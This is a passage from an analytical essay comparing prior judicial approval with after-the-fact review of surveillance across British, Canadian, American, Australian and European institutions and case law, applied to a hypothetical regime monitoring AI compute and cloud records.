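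The objection to combining the two tasks is that IPCO ends up reviewing its own approvals. If a judicial commissioner approves a warrant that is far too broad, the inspector who later reads the file works for the same Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The roles also overlap at the top. IPCO's *Sir John Goldring Retires as Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2026) announced two new deputies, Lord Hughes and Sir Peter Gross, who both already served as judicial commissioners. An inspector may hesitate to write that a senior judge in the same organisation got the law wrong.

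IPCO has been willing to criticise the agencies whose warrants it approves. In July 2026 it published an investigation into false evidence that MI5 gave to the High Court and to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a separate court that hears complaints about surveillance. The investigation, led by Goldring, found serious and systemic failures, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). But it examined MI5's conduct rather than the commissioners', which is what the objection concerns.

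IPCO's treatment of broad warrants is better evidence on that point. In 2023 the office reviewed warrants that cover groups or whole categories of activity, because agencies were interpreting the legal categories differently. It has also been asking the government whether the list of purposes for which agencies may search bulk intercepted messages is too general. Agencies cite the full list in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. IPCO's own commissioners approve both kinds of warrant, so the office does re-examine areas where it gives approval. Yet in 2024 commissioners approved all 27 applications for bulk interception and found that the listed purposes met the legal test. An outside reviewer might have asked why they approved every application while the office was questioning the list.

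Outsiders have some say through the tribunal, which can cancel a warrant. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, brought a case there, and in 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years. The groups could bring the case only because some of the facts had become public.

Money creates another conflict between the two tasks. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4 per cent to £15.31 million for 2025/26. IPCO warned that further cuts could force it to inspect less often or less thoroughly. In a combined office like IPCO, inspection is easier to cut than warrant review, because the agencies normally can't act on a warrant until a commissioner approves it.

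### Canada's separate bodies

Canada gave the two tasks to different institutions in 2019. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain ministerial authorizations before the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, can act on them. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines afterwards what the agencies did.

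The Canadian Commissioner decides whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, by the standard that Canadian courts use. He doesn't decide proportionality afresh, so his test is formally less strict than the one British commissioners have adopted. In 2025 the Commissioner, Simon Noël, received 14 authorizations and approved 13 in full and one in part, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. That is too few to compare with British refusal rates, and the cases also differ in kind, since a Canadian authorization often covers a whole class of activity for up to a year. With so few cases, Noël can spend weeks on each, while a British commissioner may have several to decide in a day.

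The Canadian review agency does not grant approvals, so it can report that an authorization was too loose without having to defend its own decision or embarrass a colleague. Separating review from approval makes it harder for the Commissioner to learn from past operations. Canadian law tries to make up for this by having him send his decisions to the review agency and entitling him to the parts of its reports that concern his work.

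A British inspector who discovers that an agency is storing data badly can tell a commissioner the same afternoon, before she signs the next renewal, which is faster than exchanging reports. The British arrangement is probably better for handling mistakes by the agencies, which approvers are least able to see. Canada's is better at exposing an approver who has become too lenient. Britain could get some of that benefit without splitting IPCO if an outside body reread a sample of approved warrants each year.

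## What can American and Australian reviewers do after the event?

PCLOB in the United States and the INSLM in Australia can read secret files, question officials and publish their conclusions, but neither can stop a programme. If either thinks a surveillance law is too broad, it can only advise the government and the legislature to change it, whereas a British commissioner who thinks a warrant is too broad can block it.

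PCLOB mostly studies how agencies run their counterterrorism programmes, though it also advises on the laws and policies behind them. The Monitor starts with the law and asks whether it is still necessary, is proportionate to the threat and adequately protects individual rights. If both reviewed compute monitoring, PCLOB would examine how officials had used the chip registry, and the Monitor would ask whether the registry law should remain in force.

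| | PCLOB | INSLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | A 2004 statute that Congress rewrote in 2007 | A 2010 statute |
| Membership | Five members, no more than three from one party | One Monitor |
| Access to secrets | Agency records, including classified ones | All relevant material, whatever its classification |
| Power to compel evidence | Can ask the Attorney General to subpoena people outside the executive branch | Can compel answers directly |
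| Staff and money | A full-time chair, four part-time members and permanent staff, on a budget from Congress | One Monitor, full-time only since 2023, with a small office on a government budget |
| Publication | Public reports as far as secrecy allows, with classified versions for Congress and the agencies | Reports to the government, which tables them in Parliament |
| Recommendations | Agencies can decline them | The government can decline them or merely "note" them |

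The power to compel evidence would matter a great deal for compute monitoring, because private companies hold much of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer wanted to know how often the agency had asked Merrow's cloud provider for customer files without putting the request in writing. The Australian Monitor could summon the provider's managers. PCLOB would have to rely on them to cooperate voluntarily or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The Attorney General belongs to the government under review and can refuse if he gives written reasons.

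### The board that lost its quorum

Congress gave PCLOB five members so that no single person would control its findings. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. Members who disagree with a report can publish their own views alongside it. The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*.

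On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign. They refused and lost their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The third Democrat also left, and one seat was already empty, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

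LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. They alleged that the president had removed them only to deny the board a quorum and to keep Congress from learning how his administration treated privacy. The board's statute has no provision on removal, so both sides argue from its history. The 2004 version placed the board inside the Executive Office of the President and let the president dismiss its members at will. In 2007 Congress moved the board out of that office and deleted the clause on dismissal.

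The members' lawyer told appeals judges in November 2026 that these changes showed Congress wanted the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The Justice Department argues that the statute contains no clear protection against removal and that the 2007 rewrite could not plausibly have created one (MLex, 2025, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*).

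District Judge Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the FISC, ruled for the members in his *Memorandum Opinion* of May 2025. He called PCLOB an independent, nonpartisan board of experts, held that Congress had implicitly limited the president's power to remove its members, and ordered the government to reinstate them. On 1 July three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They reasoned that officials of this rank generally serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly limits his power, and that forcing the president to work with officials he had dismissed would do irreparable harm.

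The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress can't require the president to have a reason for dismissing an FTC commissioner. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

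*Slaughter* doesn't settle the PCLOB case. The members can point out that the majority relied on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue in federal court, none of which PCLOB has. But the government can point out that the Court overruled the precedent that had created an exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power, which would have fitted PCLOB well. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urges the appeals judges to side with the members and warns that the case could affect other agencies. The appeals court had not ruled by early December.

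Even a victory wouldn't give the board a quorum. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the extra year he could have served while awaiting a successor has also ended. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by writing quorum rules into more statutes, which would reduce the president's control by stopping a commission with too few members from acting. An FTC without a quorum, for example, can't regulate companies on his behalf. But a quorum rule has the opposite effect on a watchdog like the PCLOB, which can't open new investigations into the president's programmes without a quorum. A president who wants less scrutiny therefore gains by emptying its seats.

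After *Slaughter*, designers of an American reviewer for compute monitoring also face a trade-off between the reviewer's power and its members' protection from dismissal. If members could order a cloud provider to restore Merrow's access, the president would almost certainly be free to dismiss them. Members who could only give advice would have a stronger but still uncertain claim to protection.

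### The staff report of April 2026

PCLOB's staff kept working after the removals. In October 2024, while the board still had a quorum, its members had adopted a policy for publishing staff work without one, and that December they approved a new study of Section 702. That study led to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which came out on 2 April, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. It lists Williams as the only board member, and the staff acknowledge that no board with a quorum voted on it.

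The staff concluded that Section 702 remains highly valuable and that the FBI now mostly follows the rules when it searches the collected messages for information about Americans. Under the 2024 law, a supervisor or lawyer must normally approve each search in advance. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check it afterwards. In the first year of this system, 98.66 per cent of the searches complied with the rules.

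Sixteen days before the report came out, the FISC issued its secret ruling against filters that let officials pick out an American's messages. The staff don't mention the ruling. They couldn't have described it in public, and they limited their analysis to procedures the court had approved by 2025. The classified version Congress received may cover the ruling.

The public version does discuss one FBI filter at length, as a problem that the government had already fixed. The FBI had used it since 2014. In August 2024, during a review of a field office, Justice Department lawyers asked whether each use counted as a new search. They decided in February 2025 that it did, and the FBI switched the filter off. Engineers rebuilt it to record each use and prompt for the usual approval and justification, and the FBI switched it back on.

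PCLOB's staff consider the earlier risk to privacy minimal, because the filter almost always showed officials messages that their original search had already found. That is a fair point about how much officials could read, but the rules also exist to make officials explain why they are looking for a particular American, and the old filter let them avoid that.

The compliance rate leaves out filtered searches for roughly ten of the twelve months in question, because the FBI did not record them. Critics found the same gap in the government's later figure of 98.9 per cent. The Justice Department investigated and found no sign that officials had misused the filter, but it had no record of their filtering to examine. A member of Congress who read only the public report before the April vote would not have learned that the court had just objected to filters again.

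Critics objected mainly to who wrote the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that the report came from a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another campaign group, said it was "not a real PCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden accused Williams of calling for more warrantless spying. He was presumably referring to the staff's warning that FBI officials may now be searching too little. The warning was unusual because the board has mostly looked for misuse.

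The report's defenders have good arguments too. A board with a quorum approved the study, and a PCLOB spokesperson pointed out that such a board had also adopted the rules for publishing staff reports. The finding that compliance has improved also matches the FISC's opinion of March 2025 and a report by the Justice Department's inspector general that October, neither of which depended on Williams. The staff also published figures that are awkward for the FBI. Its searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the FBI told the staff it had not formally examined why.

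The critics have a stronger case about the lack of dissent. A single member can supervise careful work, but no one of equal rank can publish a disagreement with her. Another member might have challenged the word "minimal" or asked what the compliance rate left out, and the public could have read that dissent, as it could when members split over PCLOB's 2023 report on the same programme.

### Australia's Monitor and Inspector-General

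In Australia, the Monitor reviews national security laws, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security reviews operations. The Inspector-General inspects the intelligence agencies' files, investigates complaints and can question officials under oath. If the domestic security service tapped the wrong phone, the Inspector-General would find out how it happened and recommend a remedy. The Monitor doesn't handle individual complaints but could examine whether the law had made such a mistake too easy. Both reviewers are useful because the fault may lie in how an agency used the law or in the law itself.

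Jake Blight, who became the first full-time Monitor in November 2023, reviewed three powers that Parliament had given the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission in 2021. A data disruption warrant lets officers alter or delete data on a computer to frustrate a crime. A network activity warrant lets them collect intelligence on a criminal group that operates online, and an account takeover warrant lets them take control of a person's online account. The Inspector-General oversees the use of network activity warrants, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman oversees the use of the other two.

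Blight examined the law, reviewed warrants that the agencies had obtained, and consulted outside the government. In July 2025 he gave the government 21 recommendations. He advised that the police keep all three powers and that the commission lose data disruption, provided that the government introduced a new system for issuing the warrants.

His main criticism was that members of the Administrative Review Tribunal had issued every warrant he examined. He called this "inappropriate and unsustainable", according to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*. The tribunal ordinarily reviews government decisions on matters such as visas and benefits. Its members serve fixed terms and depend on the government for reappointment.

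Blight also objected that the process dated from more than a century ago, when warrants were for physical searches. A family knows when the police search its house and can complain, but someone whose account they secretly enter may never find out. Officers can also collect far more from an account than they could carry out of a house.

He proposed that retired judges issue the warrants, with access to independent technical advice. A retired judge has less reason than a tribunal member to worry about reappointment. He also proposed involving a public interest monitor, a lawyer who tests applications on behalf of the public. The Australian states of Queensland and Victoria already use them. Unlike the FISC's friends of the court, who mostly deal with difficult questions of law, a public interest monitor can challenge the facts in an ordinary application.

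The government tabled its response on 10 February 2026. It agreed to take data disruption away from the commission. It only "noted" Blight's recommendations on the warrant system and said it would consider them in a wider review of electronic surveillance law. Officials had started that review in 2020, expecting it to take two years, and still hadn't finished it. Meanwhile, the government would extend the powers, which were due to expire in September 2026. The police would therefore keep them without the new system Blight had made a condition of his support.

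The government had a reasonable argument for waiting, because many other surveillance powers raise the same question about who should issue warrants, and reforming them together would avoid building a separate system for three of them. Blight welcomed the government's prompt response and its recognition that independent authorization matters, but he called the reform urgent. Much of the pressure to follow his advice came from the expiry date, since the police would have lost the powers if the government had done nothing. By promising an extension first, the government gave up a deadline that might have forced it to act.

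The Monitor can also advise before a law passes. The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's *Submission to the Inquiry into the Crimes and Other Legislation Amendment Bill* records Blight's 2026 comments on the bill, which related to the 2021 powers. The Monitor's list of submissions also includes one to a parliamentary inquiry on artificial intelligence.

### What late review can find, and what it costs

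Reviewers can find some faults only by reading many files together. From 2019 to 2021, Justice Department auditors found tens of thousands of improper FBI searches from "batch jobs", in which an official runs many search terms at once with a single justification. If the official enters fifty phone numbers from a terrorist's contact list and two of them don't meet the standard, all fifty searches break the rules. The FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches in 2021 and for all batches in September 2023. Since then, auditors have found only a few improper batches, according to PCLOB's staff.

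Looking at many cases together also helps reviewers avoid blaming a whole agency for one person's mistake. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29 per cent of the FBI searches that auditors reviewed broke the rules. Without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, the share would have been 1.61 per cent. In Australia, Blight had to look at more than one warrant to see that tribunal members had issued them all.

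Reviewers can also ask after the event whether a power works, while an applicant can only predict that it will. PCLOB's staff reported results, such as the arrest of people who had planned to attack a concert in Europe. But the intelligence agencies supplied these examples and had an interest in choosing impressive ones. A large share of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702, which shows that officials use it widely but not how often it changed a decision.

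A reviewer of compute monitoring might get clearer answers by counting how many suspicions proved correct. Suppose officials opened 400 companies' cloud records in a year because they suspected forbidden sharing. If only three of those suspicions proved correct, the officials would need either a better test for opening records or a good explanation for why so few were right.

Safeguards also have side effects, which take time to appear. The FBI used 57,094 search terms for Americans in 2023 but only 7,413 in 2025. The FISC had welcomed an earlier fall as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. Justice Department officials suggested to PCLOB's staff that long forms, constant audits and fear of discipline might also be discouraging proper searches. They had heard of FBI employees reading messages by hand instead of searching them, which is slow and could expose more private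 messages than a search would. This evidence is weak, because neither the department nor the FBI has systematically studied the causes of the decline. But a compute agency could have the same problem if its officials phoned a cloud provider informally about Merrow to avoid filling in a long form.

This wider view comes late. The FBI had used its filter for ten years before Justice Department lawyers questioned it. The FISC had reviewed the programme regularly in that time and PCLOB had published two full reports on it, so reviewers working after the event can miss a fault repeatedly. Australian police had held the 2021 powers for almost four years when Blight delivered his report. A reviewer of a law needs some of that time to gather evidence of how it works, but a report four years later would be of little use to Merrow if the agency had wrongly cut off its training run.

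Governments can also ignore the advice when it finally arrives. PCLOB has had successes, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, the year after the board called for it to stop. But Blight's good evidence wasn't enough, because the government could accept much of his argument and still postpone the reform.

Both bodies also depend on the government to fill their posts. The Australian office is more fragile in one respect, because a single vacancy leaves it without a Monitor. Blight's three-year term was due to end in November 2026. In 2014 the Australian government proposed to abolish the office and left it vacant for months before dropping the proposal.

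## When does the law require approval in advance?

A government can rely on advisory reviewers such as PCLOB or the INSLM only if no constitution or treaty requires independent approval first. European and American courts often require such approval when officials secretly collect people's communications or track their movements. They require much less when officials want a company's business records, especially if the company knows about the demand and can challenge it in court. Compute records are mostly business records, so legislatures have wide latitude to choose between prior approval and after-the-fact review.

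### Secret surveillance under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. States may interfere with these only under a law, and only as far as necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights first applied this test to a system of secret surveillance in *Klass v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers had challenged a law that let ministers order the interception of letters and phone calls without court approval.

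Germany won the case. *Judicial Oversight of Surveillance* (McIntyre, 2016) recounts that the judges thought it desirable in principle for a judge to supervise such powers, because officials can easily abuse them. But they accepted other supervisors who were independent and had enough power to exercise "effective and continuous control". The case gives only limited support to after-the-fact review on its own, because a three-member commission supervised the German minister, and in practice he sought its consent before an order took effect, except in urgent cases.

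The court was stricter in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016). Two members of a Hungarian watchdog group challenged the powers of a police anti-terrorism unit, which could search homes and read messages for 90 days at a time with only the justice minister's approval. The court found a violation, partly because the minister, as a politician in the government, was not an independent check. It added that independent approval in advance is not always required, since extensive review by judges afterwards may make up for its absence. Hungary had no such review, and it never told people that it had watched them.

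*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* concerned bulk interception, in which an agency copies huge volumes of internet traffic and searches them later. In 2018, a first panel of the European Court of Human Rights held that judicial authorization was not a "necessary requirement", according to *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities* (Murray, Fussey et al., 2021). In May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber decided that an independent body, though not necessarily a court, must approve bulk interception at the outset, when officials settle its purpose and scope. Britain already had a commissioner who inspected the agencies and a tribunal that heard complaints, and the judges thought well of both. They still found a violation, partly because a minister had approved the warrants without independent authorization. By then, Parliament had introduced the "double lock", which requires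 a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant.

While the case was pending, Murray and colleagues argued that courts should not excuse a weak approval stage because later supervision is strong. The Grand Chamber partly agreed. It still judged the British system as a whole, but it found that good inspections did not make up for the missing approval.

A rule that secretly sent traffic readings from every data centre to an intelligence agency could resemble bulk interception, especially since the Grand Chamber applied the same safeguards to data about messages as to their contents. A chip registry is much less like bulk interception, because Merrow would fill in the form itself and know what the government had learned. Under the Convention, states can also choose who gives approval. The EU's rights agency found that judges, ministers and expert bodies approved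 targeted surveillance in different member states, and that six states used two or more approval bodies (FRA, 2017).

### Inspections of a company's premises

Companies also have rights under the Convention, although the Strasbourg court gives states more leeway with business premises than with homes. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials who suspected a bakery company of fixing prices had entered its offices in 2003 and looked through business correspondence without a judge's warrant. The court held that Czech judges could have made up for the missing warrant by examining afterwards whether the inspection had been necessary and whether it had gone too far. The company won because the judges had considered its fine and the cartel case but neither of those questions.

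A year earlier, in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the court had found no violation when officials took far more data. Norwegian tax inspectors ordered a company to hand over a copy of a server it shared with other firms. No judge approved the order beforehand, but the companies could complain, and the inspectors kept the copy sealed until the tax authority had dealt with the complaint.

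Sealing the data made the later complaint useful, because the inspectors had not yet read the data. Merrow's government could do the same by ordering the cloud provider to preserve the usage records and giving Merrow two weeks to object before anyone opened them. That wouldn't work if officials wanted to keep the investigation secret from Merrow, so the argument for independent approval would then be much stronger, even for the same records.

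### The EU court's rule on phone and internet records

The European Union's own court, in Luxembourg, is less willing to accept late review of access to communications data. *Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned a woman whom an Estonian court had convicted of thefts partly on the basis of phone records. Investigators had obtained the records with the approval of the public prosecutor's office. The Luxembourg court held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later argue the case is not independent enough to approve access. A court or an independent administrative body must approve it beforehand, except in urgent cases, when it must review the access soon afterwards.

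The rule covers records that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, such as whom they called and where they were. Officials can't avoid it by asking for only a few days of data. The judges rejected later review as a general substitute for advance approval because later review can't stop officials from seeing more than they need.

The EU Court of Justice relaxed the advance-approval rule for less revealing data in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21, 2024). A French agency that fights illegal file-sharing asks internet companies for the name behind an internet address. It first sends the person warnings and may then refer a repeat offender to prosecutors. The court held that the agency doesn't need approval merely to put a name to an address, as long as the companies store the data in a way that prevents anyone from building a profile of the person.

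The agency does need approval from a court or an independent body before it links a person's name to a list of works for the third time, because the list of downloaded films or books could reveal the person's politics or sexuality. Software can't make that decision alone. The same approach could work for cloud records. Officials could look up the name of the company that holds an account without approval, but would need approval before they combined that name with months of usage records.

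Merrow could use these two rulings only by analogy. They interpret a directive on electronic communications, which generally covers services that carry messages, not the rental of processing power. Both also concern the private lives of individuals, and a company has no private life in that sense.

### American warrants and records held by others

For a criminal search, the Fourth Amendment usually requires officials to get a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. In 1972 the Nixon administration argued for an exception for national security. It had only the Attorney General's approval when it recorded calls by a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, and it claimed that a judge could review the surveillance afterwards.

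In *Keith*, the Supreme Court unanimously required a warrant for domestic security surveillance, partly because later review would never reach surveillance that led to no prosecution. Later review would also miss an official who opened Merrow's cloud records, found nothing and closed the file. The justices did not decide what the Constitution requires for surveillance of foreign powers, the kind that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court now approves.

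*Keith* concerned government wiretaps, but officials who want records from a company can often rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend the doctrine to seven days of location records from a mobile phone network, because those records showed nearly everywhere the user had gone.

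The court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of it at about that time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine for a closer look and eventually received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had shared the data with Google by turning on its Location History feature. On 29 June 2026 six of the nine justices rejected both arguments. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that the Fourth Amendment applies however little information the police obtain. The court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

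Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The comparison strengthens the argument for protecting what people keep in the cloud, but it wasn't needed to decide the case, and her examples don't include a company's server logs. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material that customers treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities.

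Commentators disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine remains. TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law blog, describes its "slow death", while WilmerHale points out that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to Amazon purchases, although he believes the doctrine plainly covers them. Some state judges still apply the doctrine broadly. The lawyer William Fallon cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. That decision came before *Chatrie* and is hard to reconcile with Kagan's refusal to treat everyday phone use as sharing.

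### Hotel registers and closely regulated industries

American law also has an intermediate option, in which the holder of the records can object before handing them over. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they risked punishment.

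A police officer could issue a written demand for a hotel's register, called an administrative subpoena, and a judge would become involved only if the hotel objected. An officer who feared that the owner would alter the register could guard it until a judge heard the objection, or ask a judge for a warrant without telling the hotel. The majority expected few owners to object, so judges would have little extra work.

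The right in *Patel* belongs to whoever holds the records. Merrow could object to a demand for its own chip inventory, but if the demand goes to its cloud provider, the provider may be the only one that learns of it. Providers sometimes resist. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the police in *Chatrie* first sought more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. But a provider that sells heavily to the government may not want to argue with it over one customer.

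In a "closely regulated" industry, officials may inspect a business without a warrant and without first giving the owner a chance to object. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also tell owners to expect inspections and limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

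The government could compare exporters of advanced AI chips to gun dealers. Both sell goods that the state wants to keep from certain buyers, and US export rules already require exporters to keep records for five years and produce them on request. The comparison is much weaker for a company that only owns chips. In *Patel*, the majority refused to add hotels to the list of closely regulated industries, although cities had licensed and inspected them for generations, because running a hotel posed no clear and significant risk to the public. A judge would probably reach the same conclusion about Merrow, which uses its 500 chips to design antibiotics. Developers of the most powerful models would find it harder to argue that their work poses no such risk.

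### Chip ownership, usage totals and workload content

No court has applied these rules to a compute-monitoring programme. The table gives the likely answers for ordinary business customers.

| Kind of data | Must European officials get approval first? | Must US officials get approval first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership of chips | No, if a court can review the demand | No for routine reports, but an owner can usually object before an inspection |
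| Usage totals | Probably not, unless officials collect them secretly and in bulk | Probably not for billing totals, but unclear for detailed telemetry |
| Contents of a workload | Usually, if officials copy them secretly | Yes, if officials take them from the provider without the customer's consent |

A duty to report chip ownership is the easiest case, because it works much like the duty to report large cash transactions, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1974 when banks challenged it. The result could change if the registry listed the home addresses of a company's owners, because those are personal data.

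Usage totals resemble the bank records in *Miller*. The provider needs Merrow's chip-hours to write the invoice, and the totals reveal a company's research schedule, not a person's movements. Justice Neil Gorsuch would probably reach the same result for a different reason. He voted for Chatrie because Google's terms let users edit and delete their location records and keep others away from them, which made the records their property. Merrow can do all that with its code, but it can't edit the provider's invoices.

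Detailed telemetry is harder to classify. A provider doesn't normally need a chip's power readings every few seconds to send a bill, and such readings can show what kind of work the chip is doing. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search when its electricity meters recorded homes' consumption every 15 minutes. The court allowed this without warrants because the city wanted to run its power grid, not to prosecute anyone, but warned that it might rule differently if the intervals were shorter. A data centre has less protection than a home, but a compute agency, unlike the city, would be looking for violations.

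If courts protected usage data, the reasoning in *Chatrie* would also affect searches for unknown suspects. Suppose an official asked a provider for every customer that had used more than 5,000 chips in March, and then chose which ones to identify. Jackson objected to a similar procedure in *Chatrie* because the police chose whom to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Jackson's opinion, so it is not yet the law.

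Workload contents have the strongest protection. Under Kagan's reasoning, officials would need a warrant to take Merrow's training data from its provider, and WilmerHale notes that a federal statute already requires one for stored content. Officials can still subpoena Merrow itself, but Merrow can challenge the subpoena in court before complying. Foreign customers have less certain protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's house in Mexico from an American search, and the government could argue that it doesn't protect a foreign company renting American chips either.

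### Lisa Lu's argument about encrypted data

Many cloud customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider can't read it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the provider even while the chips process it. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that a law forcing providers to get around these protections would probably violate the Constitution in two ways.

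Lu starts with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies. Several appeals courts have allowed providers to scan customers' files for images of child abuse and report what they find, because the law requires them to report such images but not to look for them. Lu reasons that a duty to report training runs a provider already knows about would likewise be allowed, but that a provider forced to inspect workloads would be acting for the government, so the customer could challenge the inspection as a search. In her view, encrypting data, like locking a briefcase, shows that the owner reasonably expects privacy.

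The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a Fourth Amendment right to privacy. He compared it to writing a letter in an obscure language, which gives the writer no constitutional claim against a government that lawfully obtains the letter and translates it. Lu cites the reply that a secret key excludes outsiders in a way that a foreign language does not. *Chatrie*, decided after she wrote, makes this dispute less important, because Kagan treated documents on Google's servers as private without asking whether the user had encrypted them. The decision strengthens the Fourth Amendment half of Lu's argument, at least for individuals, but a judge could still issue a warrant for a particular customer's data.

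Lu also argues from the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. Some courts have treated computer code as speech. Lu concludes that officials can require a provider to report plain facts such as chip-hours, but probably can't make it write software that breaks its own privacy promises. If she is right, even a judge's prior approval wouldn't make a general duty to write such software constitutional.

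Lu's forced-speech argument against requiring providers to build decryption tools is weaker. The main cases she cites concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption code, whereas a decryption tool that a provider runs privately on its own servers communicates very little. Lu replies that a provider's security design expresses its views on privacy, but almost any product reflects its maker's views, and safety rules often change products. Since 1994, a federal law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, and courts have not treated that as forced speech. Apple made an argument like Lu's in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts could settle the question.

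The same 1994 law doesn't require a phone company to decrypt messages if it lacks the key. A compute agency could likewise avoid making cloud providers break encryption by demanding the data from the customer, who holds the key. That would alert the customer, but it wouldn't weaken the protection of everyone else on the same cloud.

Lu recommends collecting objective usage figures but not content. She concedes that having less information will make it harder for regulators to spot dangerous work. Her distinction between usage and content is sensible for billing totals, but she doesn't say enough about fine-grained telemetry, which can reveal a good deal about a workload without anyone decrypting it.

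### How much legislatures can choose

Both the European and the American cases allow more than one model for chip ownership and ordinary usage totals. A legislature could require a judge's approval for each file or let an inspector review a sample each month. European states would still have to give companies an effective way to challenge intrusive demands in court, and American officials would usually have to let the record-holder object first. The cases on asset freezes and penalties set separate rules for enforcement.

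Legislatures can also give more protection than the courts require. Two years after *Miller*, Congress gave bank customers the right to be notified of many federal demands for their records and to challenge them. The law covered individuals and small partnerships but not corporations. The federal statute on stored data also protects business customers. In a criminal investigation, officials can get basic account details from a public cloud provider with a subpoena, but they need a court order for more detailed records of use. Congress could extend that rule to compute monitoring or exempt monitoring from it.

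Even a clear duty to get approval can be hard to enforce when the monitoring is secret. Since *Klass*, the Strasbourg court has let people complain if a secret surveillance law could affect them, without proof that anyone watched them. American courts usually ask for evidence of an actual or imminent injury. McIntyre points out that this requirement has defeated challenges to mass surveillance, because people can't prove an injury that the government keeps secret. Merrow would have the same difficulty if the official opened its records secretly and the provider wasn't allowed to tell it.

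## What makes an early or a late check work better?

Where the law allows either prior authorization or after-the-fact review, a legislature needs other grounds for choosing between them. Two theories from the 1980s offer some, although neither concerns surveillance. One compares safety rules with lawsuits as ways to prevent accidents, and the other compares two ways Congress can supervise government agencies.

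### Safety rules and lawsuits

A government can require a chemical plant to install a safety valve before it opens, or let the neighbours sue if the plant explodes. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine which approach works better.

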